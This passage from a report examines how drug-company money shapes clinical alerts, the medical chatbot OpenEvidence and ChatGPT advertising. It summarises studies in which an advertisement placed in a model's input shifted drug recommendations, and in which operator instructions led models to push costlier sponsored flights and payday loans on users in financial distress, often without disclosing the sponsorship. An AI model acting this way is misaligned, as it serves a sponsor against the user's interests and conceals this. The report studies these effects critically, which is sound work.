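If habit is the cause, learning about the scheme might weaken the effect. Li and Zhou divided the states by how often people there searched Google for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021, after the settlement became public. The lasting effect was 22.3% in states with fewer searches and 8.8% in states with more. They interpret this as evidence that awareness helped doctors correct themselves. But national searches did not jump when the settlement was announced, and many people who search for a record system by name are probably trying to log in. The searches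 may therefore reflect the software's popularity more than awareness of the scandal.

State restrictions on opioids made less difference. The estimates were similar in states that limited how many days a prescription could cover and in states that required doctors to check a patient's prescription history.

### A heart failure alert that AstraZeneca paid for

Sponsored prompts can also promote treatment that patients need. Four classes of drugs, taken together, help people with weakly pumping hearts live longer, but many patients don't receive all four. In the PROMPT-HF trial, Ghazi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022) tested whether an alert could change that. AstraZeneca funded the trial and employed three of the authors, according to I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022). The company sells dapagliflozin, which belongs to one of the four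 classes, the SGLT2 inhibitors.

The investigators chose the 100 clinicians at Yale New Haven Health who saw the most outpatients with this condition, and randomly assigned them to receive the alert or not. According to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022), the alert appeared when the clinician opened the order-entry screen. It showed the patient's heart function, blood pressure and kidney tests, highlighted which of the four drug classes the patient was not taking, and linked to a ready-made set of orders for the missing drugs.

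Within 30 days, 176 of 685 patients in the alert group (25.7%) had started at least one more drug class, compared with 117 of 625 in the other group (18.7%). After adjustment, patients in the alert group were 1.41 times as likely to have a class added (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.93). Ghazi and colleagues had planned the trial around a gain of 10 percentage points, but the actual gain was 7.

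| Drug class | Already taking it | Added with alert | Added without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 84% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| ACE inhibitors and related drugs | 71% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists | 29% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 11% | 9.8% | 7.5% |

Only the increase in beta-blockers was statistically significant on its own. Prescriptions for SGLT2 inhibitors, the class AstraZeneca sells, rose by 2.3 percentage points (P = 0.41), which could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the sponsor gained sales. AstraZeneca still had good reason to support an alert that named no brand, because nearly nine in ten of these patients were not yet taking an SGLT2 inhibitor. Purdue had a similar incentive because of its share of the market for branded extended-release opioids. The important difference is that the heart failure alert was consistent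 with treatment guidelines.

Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than either of the other two studies. But the investigators compared the alert with no alert, not with an independently designed one, so the trial can't show whether AstraZeneca's money influenced the content. It also took place in a single health system, which was running a wider campaign for the same guidelines. The American College of Cardiology's *Electronic Alert Improves Guideline Adherence for Heart Failure Treatment* (2022) notes that the trial did not assess whether patients' health improved.

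Drug makers are still involved in work of this kind. *A Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support* (Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a trial of an AI-based heart failure tool. The listed affiliations include Novartis, which sells the heart failure drug Entresto.

An alert based on good evidence can also fail. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?* describes a publicly funded trial with 146 clinicians at a large academic health system. The alert warned that antipsychotics raise the risk of death in patients with dementia. If clinicians prescribed one anyway, the order defaulted to a lower dose for a shorter time. The alert did not significantly reduce prescribing overall, although it seemed to work better among clinicians who prescribed these drugs often.

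### Why a banner and a prompt may work differently

A GP can learn to ignore a banner, which requires no action. Practice Fusion's alerts prompted doctors to act on something in the patient's record, and the heart failure alert also put orders for the missing drugs one click away.

Small changes to the ordering process can have large effects. In *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, Wang (2026) studied a Chinese hospital that reordered its drop-down menus to list the recommended way of giving a drug first. Errors in that choice fell by 46%. Dosing errors fell by 39% after the hospital pre-filled a conservative dose. However, the study had no comparison hospital, and errors may have gradually risen again afterwards.

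Doctors could also discount a banner as advertising, but they had no such reason to be wary of Practice Fusion's alerts. The heart failure alert didn't look like advertising either, but a doctor who checked its advice would have found that it agreed with the guideline. Even so, clinicians accepted only a quarter of its recommendations immediately and said they would deal with another 48% later.

Like defaults, prompts probably have most influence on doctors who aren't already doing what they suggest. The antipsychotic alert, which aimed to reduce prescribing, seemed to work best on heavy prescribers. The opioid alerts aimed to increase prescribing, and Li and Zhou found that their estimated effect was largest among doctors who had no extended-release opioid claims in 2015 and fell to zero at around three claims. The opioid pattern may be partly an artefact, because heavy prescribers everywhere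 had further to fall as opioid use declined, and the equation has no separate term for heavy prescribers in the comparison group.

The evidence of a difference between banners and prompts is also weaker than "no effect" and "5.9%" suggest. For the example brand with 30% of its class, the top of Henderson's confidence interval would mean about 4% more prescriptions. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Henderson and colleagues looked at which brand a GP chose within a class, while Li and Zhou counted all the extended-release opioids a doctor prescribed. None of these studies isolated the effect of the disguise, which would require showing the same sponsored message to some doctors as a labelled banner and to others as an unlabelled alert.

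## Who pays for the medical AI that doctors and patients use now?

Drug and device companies pay for OpenEvidence by advertising in it. Its maker says most American doctors now use the chatbot. UpToDate, an older rival, charges for subscriptions and takes no drug advertising. ChatGPT, which both doctors and patients use, began carrying advertisements in February 2026. It now accepts some health advertisers, but prescription drugs aren't on its list of eligible products.

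### OpenEvidence's users and income

OpenEvidence answers medical questions with a summary and links to the supporting research. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) explains that doctors sign up with the number the federal government issues to licensed providers and pay nothing. The company told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, or 65%, use it, and that they used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. That would average about 41 encounters per doctor.

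Surveys give lower figures, though they are hard to compare with the company's. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that in a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, 36% used OpenEvidence, 83% ChatGPT, 50% Gemini and 32% UpToDate's AI search. The seven-country average probably understates American use of OpenEvidence. Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that 45% of 1,000 physicians surveyed in 2025 used OpenEvidence.

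By early 2026, OpenEvidence was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, mainly from drug advertising, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026). Investors had also put in nearly $700 million. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* that they valued the company at $15 billion by October.

The company says it shows advertisements on 5% of questions. Doctors were asking about 30 million questions a month by spring 2026, so roughly 1.5 million a month would have carried advertising. Revenue of $100 million a year would be about $5.50 per question with advertising, and probably more if revenue had grown since the winter. If an extra prescription is worth $300 to a manufacturer, the advertising pays for itself when one in 54 of those questions leads to an extra prescription.

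### Where OpenEvidence's advertisements appear

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, told MedCity News that the advertisement appears for the few seconds the software takes to gather evidence and disappears once the answer is ready. Nadler thinks doctors don't mind because they would have to wait anyway.

The company's written policy (OpenEvidence, 2024) allows much more than this, including banners, videos, small advertiser-run sites and "native advertisements", a term that usually means advertising styled to match the content around it. A click may take the doctor to the advertiser's website or to a "sponsored content area" within OpenEvidence. The policy dates from August 2024, and the company can change it at any time.

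Drug makers may also be able to buy things other than advertising. OpenEvidence's terms of use (2025) list "sponsored programs" separately from advertising, and Epocrates' terms similarly mention "sponsored programming". The phrase could cover anything from a lecture to a patient-support scheme.

OpenEvidence collects information about the topics a doctor engages with and can use it to tailor advertisements to the doctor's specialty and interests. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, an investor in the company, told MedCity News that advertisers get "more precise targeting than other channels" because they reach doctors when they are searching.

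### What outsiders can check

OpenEvidence says that the system that produces its answers and the system that displays advertisements are "fully unconnected", and that advertisers will never be able to influence an answer. The first claim is hard to take literally, because its advertising policy also allows "contextual advertising", which normally means matching an advertisement to what the user is reading or asking. To match an advertisement to a question about migraine, the advertising system has to receive some information about the question. But it can receive that information without influencing the answer, and advertising funding alone doesn't show that anyone has altered the answers.

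Any doctor with an account can check whether advertisements are labeled and disappear on time. A few hundred doctors could test the 5% figure by logging their questions. But the most important claim is the separation, and outsiders have to take the company's word for it because they can't inspect how its systems are connected.

Most doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the sources linked in an answer only when the result was unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. An answer that picked the sponsor's drug from three suitable ones wouldn't be unexpected, so these doctors would probably not check its sources.

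A manufacturer can also try to influence the answers without paying OpenEvidence. The tool relies on content from partners such as the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA, the Cochrane reviews and the main US cancer guidelines. EMARKETER advises drug marketers to find out which AI tools their target doctors use, then get their material into the journals, trial registries and professional publications those tools draw on. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues ask in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* how far licensing deals determine which evidence the tool summarises. They write for Open Pharma, which promotes open publication of drug-company research. A new drug with ten company-funded trials in the licensed journals could give the software more to retrieve than an old generic that nobody has paid to study for years.

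### From the doctor's phone to the patient's record

Doctors adopted OpenEvidence individually, often without their hospital's knowledge. Hospitals are now building it into their electronic health records. In March 2026, Mount Sinai in New York signed what OpenEvidence called its first such deal. Doctors there can open OpenEvidence from a patient's record, but the agreement gives the company no access to patient data.

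Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles went further in May with a version of OpenEvidence that links the medical literature to the patient's previous procedures, medications, allergies and other conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*). On 3 December, OpenEvidence offered to integrate its software into every US hospital's electronic health records for free (Hughes 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

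Practice Fusion was also free and worked inside the patient's record. It let Purdue help design its advice, which OpenEvidence promises never to do. But a tool with access to a patient's medication list could be far more useful to advertisers than one that has only the doctor's specialty, so hospitals have reason to specify in their contracts whether advertisements may appear in the record and what data may be used to select them.

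### Doximity, UpToDate and the hospital tools

Doximity, an online network for doctors, bought an AI company that searches and summarises medical literature. According to EMARKETER, Doximity and OpenEvidence accept targeted drug advertising, but UpToDate does not.

Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate and has added a chatbot to this long-established reference. EBSCO sells a similar product, DynaMed, to health systems and uses the contrast with advertising-funded tools as a selling point. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey* cites a JAMA article about tools that show advertisements alongside material for which doctors can earn continuing-education credits. EBSCO compares this with drug makers' direct funding of doctors' education, which it regards as a past practice. The comparison is fair to raise, but EBSCO gains if hospitals come to distrust free tools.

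A subscription removes the advertiser's influence, but the buyer's own interests can still shape the tool's answers. Cedars-Sinai, for example, plans to add its own treatment protocols to OpenEvidence. These may well improve care, but a hospital could also use such protocols to save money.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to organisations through its sales team and introduced a separate ChatGPT for Clinicians in spring 2026. OpenAI does not list either among the plans that may show advertisements. But many of the 83% of surveyed physicians who use ChatGPT may use the free version, where they can see advertisements.

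### How ChatGPT's advertisements work

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States and had extended the test to 89 countries by October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on it. Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

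Only adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans see advertisements. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and features.

Advertisements in ChatGPT normally appear below the answer, with a label. A language model processes the conversation and selects candidate advertisements (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The system then ranks them by several factors, including relevance and each advertiser's bid. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories about the user.

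When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it said it would show the most relevant eligible advertiser first and didn't mention bidding. In May, OpenAI announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that advertisers could bid for clicks and buy space through a self-service website.

ChatGPT users can ask why they are seeing an advertisement, an option that GPs using Medical Director never had. ChatGPT's advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. American drug makers could learn much more about doctors by buying prescription records.

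OpenAI says in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT can't see them by default. If a user chooses the menu option "Ask ChatGPT" to ask about an ad, the advertiser's text becomes part of the model's input, though OpenAI says that advertisers still have no influence over the reply. As with OpenEvidence, users can check that ads are labeled, but not that they are kept separate from the replies.

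### Which health advertisers OpenAI accepts

OpenAI promised in February to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical advice, but the promise remained on its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), even after an August update.

OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026), which date from 20 November, bar advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. A student who asks how statins work might see an advertisement, but a woman who asks about her father's heart failure should not. The software has to tell these conversations apart, even though people often ask about their own illness in general terms.

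OpenAI considers nine kinds of health advertising in the United States and approves advertisers case by case. Hospitals and urgent-care centres, dentists, opticians, health insurers, and sellers of diagnostic tests, supplements, consumer health gadgets and apps, and minimally invasive cosmetic treatments can apply. OpenAI also considers disease awareness campaigns that don't argue for a policy. It generally prohibits health advertising outside the United States.

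Prescription drugs are not on the list. OpenAI doesn't name them among its banned advertisements either, but it restricts all regulated medical products, so they seem to be ineligible for now. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which cover product listings rather than advertisements, do prohibit prescription-only medicines. EMARKETER thinks ChatGPT and Gemini are unlikely to accept direct promotion of prescription drugs soon.

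Drug makers may be able to advertise through disease awareness campaigns. The maker of a migraine drug could pay for an advertisement that urges people with frequent headaches to see a doctor, without mentioning the drug. The policy doesn't specify whether a drug maker could get approval for this. Medicines Australia's code leaves a similar opening for "non-promotional" education.

SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking advertisements, put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in July. Advertisements appeared with 28.69% of the questions it classed as healthcare, compared with 25.94% overall. This suggests that health-related shopping questions attract advertising about as often as other shopping questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that SE Ranking didn't include the list of questions in its report. So the result can't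 show whether any advertisement broke the rule on personal health conversations.

### Hospitals that advertise in ChatGPT

In November 2026 WebMD Ignite, a marketing company, began selling a service that helps US health systems advertise in ChatGPT. According to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026), the company developed the service with OpenAI. WebMD Ignite plans and runs the campaigns, while OpenAI decides who may advertise, approves the advertisements and controls where they appear. The first campaigns include one for cardiology at a leading academic medical centre.

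The hospital pays to advertise to likely patients in a chosen area while they are asking about a relevant subject. WebMD Ignite also considers which services the hospital wants to expand. If someone asks ChatGPT where to get a heart scan, it may correctly explain what the scan involves, but the advertisement below the answer might lead to a hospital that charges twice as much as a nearby clinic.

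### Google

Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. SE Ranking found them on 2.64% of healthcare searches in June. However, it used different questions from the ChatGPT study and found only 91 advertisements in the healthcare group, so the true gap between the two companies may be much smaller or larger.

Google's AI also reaches people who never open a chatbot. Pennic cites a Stanford report that found Google's AI summaries in 92% of searches about symptoms and 90% of searches about treatments. Google is also exploring advertising models for its chatbot, Gemini, according to EMARKETER.

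### Paying to find patients

A manufacturer can also pay for software that finds patients who might need its product. Merck paid for vaccine alerts in Practice Fusion that used a simple rule to pick out patients.

AI can extend this to people with undiagnosed disease. Anumana's software, for example, looks for signs of a weak heart in an ordinary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Novartis is among the affiliations listed for the tool's trial, but that doesn't show that Novartis pays when hospitals use the software.

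A drug company could profit from paying for diagnostic software even if the software never mentioned its drug. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company sells the only drug for a rare heart disease at $80,000 a year. Software reads 100,000 electrocardiograms and flags 500 people, of whom 50 turn out to have the disease and 10 start the drug. The company earns $800,000 a year from those 10 patients, so it could pay several hundred thousand dollars for the software and still profit.

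The 50 patients may benefit greatly from a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. But 450 healthy people have had a worrying result and a follow-up scan, which they or their insurers paid for. If the company can influence how strong a sign must be before the software flags a patient, it has a reason to keep that threshold low, because it profits from each extra patient and pays for none of the extra scans. It also has no reason to fund a search for a disease whose best treatment is a cheap generic.

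### The main arrangements compared

| Tool | Who pays | What they buy | What the company or news reports disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Mainly drug and device companies | Advertisements shown to doctors, mostly while they wait for an answer | Advertisements are labelled; the company says they can't affect answers |
| UpToDate | Subscribers | Use of the reference work and its chatbot | It takes no drug advertising |
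| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | Advertisers, and Go subscribers | A labelled advertisement, usually below an answer on a related subject | Users can ask why they see an advertisement; OpenAI says it can't affect answers |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Healthcare organisations | Use of the tool by their staff | OpenAI lists only Free and Go as plans with advertisements |
| Practice Fusion's vaccine alerts (discontinued) | Merck | A reminder to the doctor when a patient was due for a vaccine | News stories had covered sponsored vaccine alerts by 2014 |

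## Do AI models favour advertised or familiar drugs?

In experiments, many AI models favour advertised or familiar drugs. In one study, placing a drug advertisement just before a medical question raised the advertised drug's average share of recommendations across 12 models from 35% to 47.6%, although three of the models showed no clear effect. When another team asked five models to choose between products with the same active ingredient, without showing them an advertisement, the models nearly always named the same product, usually a well-known brand. Neither team tested whether the recommendations affected real prescriptions.

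### An advertisement before the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported the advertising experiment in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. They tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 physician-written clinical cases. According to Shryock, a model received each case either alone or immediately after a real drug advertisement. The test was paired, with the same patient details and treatment options in both versions.

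In the main experiment in Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, the model had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement was labelled as paid content and described the product, but included no request for the model to recommend it.

A model choosing at random would pick each drug 25% of the time. The advertised drugs' share of recommendations was 35% without the advertisement and rose by nearly 13 percentage points with it, so the advertisement changed about one recommendation in eight.

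Omar and colleagues analyzed 258,559 responses, an average of about 650 per model for each case. With that many responses, random variation in individual answers can't explain the overall rise. But asking a model about the same patient hundreds of times reveals little about other patients, so the number of cases, 33, is a better guide to how widely the result applies.

### One heart failure case

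In the four largest shifts, the advertised drug went from 0% of a model's choices to 100%. Two of these shifts, in two different models, were for AstraZeneca's dapagliflozin in heart failure.

Suppose the patient is a 66-year-old man who takes no heart medicine yet, and the options are one drug from each of the four classes in the PROMPT-HF trial: a beta-blocker, an ACE inhibitor, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist and dapagliflozin. (The patient and the options other than dapagliflozin are made up.) The model recommends the beta-blocker every time without the advertisement and dapagliflozin every time with it.

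Either answer would fit the guidelines, because the man should probably end up taking all four drugs. The advertisement has changed which one he starts first. If his doctor adds the others slowly or not at all, he may go without the beta-blocker for months or years.

A model that rates the beta-blocker only slightly above dapagliflozin may still choose the beta-blocker every time, and a small push from an advertisement can reverse every answer. A shift from 0% to 100% therefore doesn't mean that the advertisement overcame a strong medical argument. The format may also make the effect look larger than it would be in practice. A doctor would more likely ask for a treatment plan, and a good plan would include all four drugs.

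Even the average shift could be valuable to a manufacturer. Suppose a manufacturer could place its advertisement in a model's input for $5.50 a question, roughly what OpenEvidence seems to earn for each question that carries advertising, and that an extra prescription is worth $300 to it. If the advertisement changed one recommendation in eight, the manufacturer would break even if doctors followed about one in seven of the changed recommendations. This is an estimate of what such influence might be worth, not evidence that any company sells it.

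### Large differences between developers

Individual models varied widely around this average. Jeannot reports that the advertised drug gained more than 20 points in all three of Google's Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. All 12 models were versions from February 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

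The differences suggest that a model can process an advertisement without favouring the product. On average, the models mentioned the advertisement in 29.9% of their free-text answers; Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 56% and GPT-4.1 in 5%. A model that identifies a passage as advertising may also give it less weight, but these figures don't establish that.

When models explained their choice in their own words, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. This difference does not by itself show that the claims persuaded the models, because an answer that recommends dapagliflozin will naturally mention its benefits, whether or not an advertisement listed them. A better comparison would be with answers that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

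The models' stated confidence did not change, so a reader could not have used it to spot the influence.

Advertisements seem to have influenced the models' recommendations mainly when several options were acceptable. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or of drugs that were clearly inferior for the patient.

### What the experiment leaves out

Omar and colleagues put the advertisement directly into the question. OpenAI and OpenEvidence both say they keep advertising separate from the systems that write their answers. If so, advertisements don't normally reach those systems as they did in the experiment. The result shows what could happen if the separation failed or a company abandoned it.

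An advertisement could also reach a model without an advertising contract. A tool that fetches a web page may take in its promotional text, and a patient may paste in an article with an advertisement in the middle. The experiment resembles these situations more than it resembles a banner that the model never receives.

Each conversation in the experiment had one advertisement and one question. A real patient might ask follow-up questions, and the advertisement's effect could fade or grow as the conversation continued. Advertisements from rival companies might partly cancel each other out. The team did not test specialised medical tools such as OpenEvidence, whose retrieved sources might reduce the influence of an advertisement.

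Comparing answers with and without an advertisement also can't show whether the models responded to the promotional language or just to the mention of the drug. A neutral paragraph about dapagliflozin, placed just before the question, might have changed their answers almost as much. Patients would get the same changed advice either way, but the remedy might differ, because removing superlatives from advertisements would do little if naming the drug were enough.

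Researchers who need hundreds of thousands of answers usually query a model through an API, which lets other software use the model. Consumers use an app, which may add instructions, web searches or memories of earlier chats. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, therefore argues for testing the consumer websites themselves. It collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from the consumer versions and APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini, and from Google's AI summaries. It notes that even repeating the same request can produce different products or sources.

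Shryock reports that US government health research grants partly funded the study, but Jeannot writes that it had no funding and that the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. Neither mentions a commercial sponsor.

### Models instructed to favour a sponsor

A tool's operator can also instruct the model to favour a sponsor. Wu and colleagues (2026), in a study separate from Wu and Bao's, tested 23 models this way, and most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models from the original study.

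The operator's instructions described the model as a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could choose between two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. Random choice would give 50%, but the sponsored flight cost more, so an assistant working for the traveller would choose the cheaper one almost every time.

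In another experiment, the user had already said which flight to book. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, usually without clearly disclosing the sponsorship. The OpenAI models behaved similarly.

In another test by Maier and colleagues, the operator told the model to promote three study services, and users then asked for help with a mathematics problem that the model could solve itself. The open-weight models mentioned a sponsor in 68% of trials. GPT-4o did so in only 4%, but it recommended the expensive flight in 45%, so a model that rarely promotes sponsors in one task may do so more often in another.

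The most troubling result concerned payday lenders, which offer short-term loans, typically at very high interest. When users described financial distress and the models had instructions to promote the lenders, the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

Maier and colleagues scored these answers by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the rate of this error at below 2%. But even if they found no such errors, a sample of 30 can't rule out a true rate of about 10%. If a tenth of the hits were warnings, the open-weight models would still have promoted a lender in about 86% of trials.

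The repeat study also had measurement problems. In an early run, the language model grading the answers reached its output limit before giving a verdict, and the software recorded every blank as "unclear". As a result, sponsored flights appeared to account for only 4.7% of recommendations. An auditor who relied on that figure would have concluded that the models hardly favoured sponsors.

GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI probably changed the model between the two tests while keeping its name.

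### Asking for a table first

In the travel experiment, Maier and colleagues added a request of about 30 tokens (words or word fragments) asking the assistant to make a neutral comparison table before recommending anything. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models.

So the models could identify the better flight even with the sponsor's instruction. The table showed both prices side by side, and a recommendation below it to pay twice as much for a similar journey would have looked absurd.

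A medical table may not work as well. Suppose a patient asks for a comparison of three blood-pressure pills, and the table has rows for effectiveness, side effects, convenience and price. Brand X costs more but needs only one dose a day. The model can still recommend it for its convenience, and an instruction from the sponsor could influence which rows appear. A doctor who doesn't know what the patient's insurance covers can't easily judge the price row either.

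The user also has to know to ask for the table. Maier and colleagues suggest that greater familiarity with AI and price-comparison websites could each protect people from expensive flights. They think neither would solve the payday-loan problem, and that only safety training of the models would.

None of these products was medical. The tests used flights, study services and loans, and participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* chose books. Developers may train models to be more careful about medicines, and a model might refuse an instruction to recommend a dangerous drug. But an instruction to prefer Brand X among three suitable pills looks harmless, like an instruction to prefer one airline. The payday-loan result also gives little reason to assume that a model will stop promoting a product because the user is vulnerable.

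### Familiar brands without an advertisement

A model can favour a product even when nobody has paid for the answer. *Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations* (Sato et al., 2026, Nature Health) tested this with more than 177,000 fictional patients. Each scenario specified a disease and an active ingredient, so the model only had to recommend a product containing that ingredient. The scenarios covered 123 combinations of disease and drug and varied the patient's demographic and economic circumstances.

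The team tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from JST, the Japanese agency that supported the research. The models produced about 880,000 recommendations.

For each ingredient, a single product received an average of 97.5% of the models' first choices. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, so an even split would have given each product about 18%. The favoured product was usually the original brand, and the models largely agreed with one another.

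This concentration is a problem because the models mostly settled on expensive products. Naming the same product every time would be sensible if it were the cheapest of several equally good generics. Wanjek reports that replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices would have raised annual drug costs in the researchers' simulation by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. That implies the original total was only about $5 million, so the increase applies to a particular set of prescriptions and not to American medicine as a whole.

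The simulation probably overstates the extra cost, because pharmacists can supply a generic where the rules allow it, even if the prescription names the brand. The extra cost would arise mainly where the doctor had forbidden substitution or the patient insisted on the product the chatbot had named.

When Sato and colleagues told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat towards them but remained concentrated on a few products. A doctor who asks for a low-cost option may therefore still not get the cheapest.

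### Is it marketing?

The favoured products tended to be highly visible in Google searches and to have their own Wikipedia pages. Advertising can add to that visibility, but so can years on the market. A drug's original brand has usually been on sale longer than its generics, and its name appears in the early trials, news reports and patients' discussions. The study therefore shows that models favour prominent products, but not how much of that prominence companies paid for.

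The question itself may also have pushed the models towards brands. Generics often go by the name of the ingredient, so a model asked for a product may give the brand because it is the only distinctive name available. An audit of mental health advice offers a useful comparison. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often models used brand names for three psychiatric drugs when talking to clinicians, to people caring for a patient and to patients themselves:

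| Drug | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Each percentage is the share of answers mentioning the drug that included its brand name, with or without the generic name. When answers to clinicians mentioned sertraline, more than four-fifths used only the generic name. Models evidently don't favour brand names in every setting, and the 97.5% figure shouldn't be taken as how often a doctor will see brand names.

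Answers to patients included the brand name about twice as often as answers to clinicians for sertraline, and nearly three times as often for aripiprazole. This may simply be good communication, since many patients know Zoloft but have never heard of sertraline. Most of these answers gave both names. The main exception was lisdexamfetamine, where a third of the answers to patients that mentioned the drug used only the brand name. A patient who learns only that name may not realise that a cheaper version could exist. The comparison covers three drugs, and the researchers treated it as exploratory.

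*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) isolated the effect of a familiar name more cleanly by giving three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. In each list, one name was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas random choice would have picked it in about 67.

A cautious shopper might also prefer a familiar brand, because one that appears nowhere else could be a scam or a poor copy. This reason is weaker for approved drugs with the same active ingredient, since a regulator has already checked the generic. The skincare result shows how much recognition can affect a choice between otherwise identical products, but it doesn't show that models would treat an approved generic like an invented moisturiser.

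### How a small preference becomes a near-monopoly

The models' training text almost certainly mentions several products for most of the ingredients Sato and colleagues tested. The way models turn a modest preference into an answer may partly explain the 97.5%.

Suppose training has led a model to give Brand X a 60% chance of being named first, with 25% for one rival and 15% for another. The operator can change these odds with a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the likeliest answer even likelier. At a temperature of 0.25, the software raises each probability to the fourth power and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

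- Brand X: 0.60⁴ = 0.1296
- First rival: 0.25⁴ = 0.0039
- Second rival: 0.15⁴ = 0.0005

Brand X's share of recommendations becomes 0.1296 ÷ 0.1340, or about 97%, up from 60% of the original preference. If a company's publicity could raise its drug's original share from 40% to 60%, the drug's share of final recommendations could rise by much more than 20 percentage points.

Later training can also narrow a model's answers. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a paper about brand preferences, cites research that traces similar-sounding output to the stage when models learn from example answers. It also cites work linking a loss of variety to a later stage, when models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. This research was not about medicines, so it only suggests a mechanism for Sato's result.

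Developers also train some models on text written by other models, and research cited in the same paper found that the new models inherit traits from the old ones. This could help explain why models from different companies agree, as could training on much of the same public text. A patient who gets the same brand suggestion from ChatGPT and Gemini therefore hasn't necessarily received two independent opinions.

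### What the tool retrieves

Retrieval gives companies another way to influence answers, because a model that hasn't learned to prefer Brand X may still be given mostly papers about Brand X before it answers. Suppose a medical library holds 50 equally relevant papers on high blood pressure, 40 about Brand X and ten about an older generic, and the maker of Brand X funded most of the 40.

A tool that retrieved five of these papers at random would get four about Brand X on average. About 31% of the time, all five would be about Brand X, and the answer would rest on no evidence about the generic, even if every paper were honest and every citation accurate. The imbalance would be worse if the company also published favourable trials more readily than unfavourable ones.

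Real tools don't select papers at random, and a good one might search for evidence on each alternative. But ranking by relevance alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a company-funded paper about Brand X can be highly relevant.

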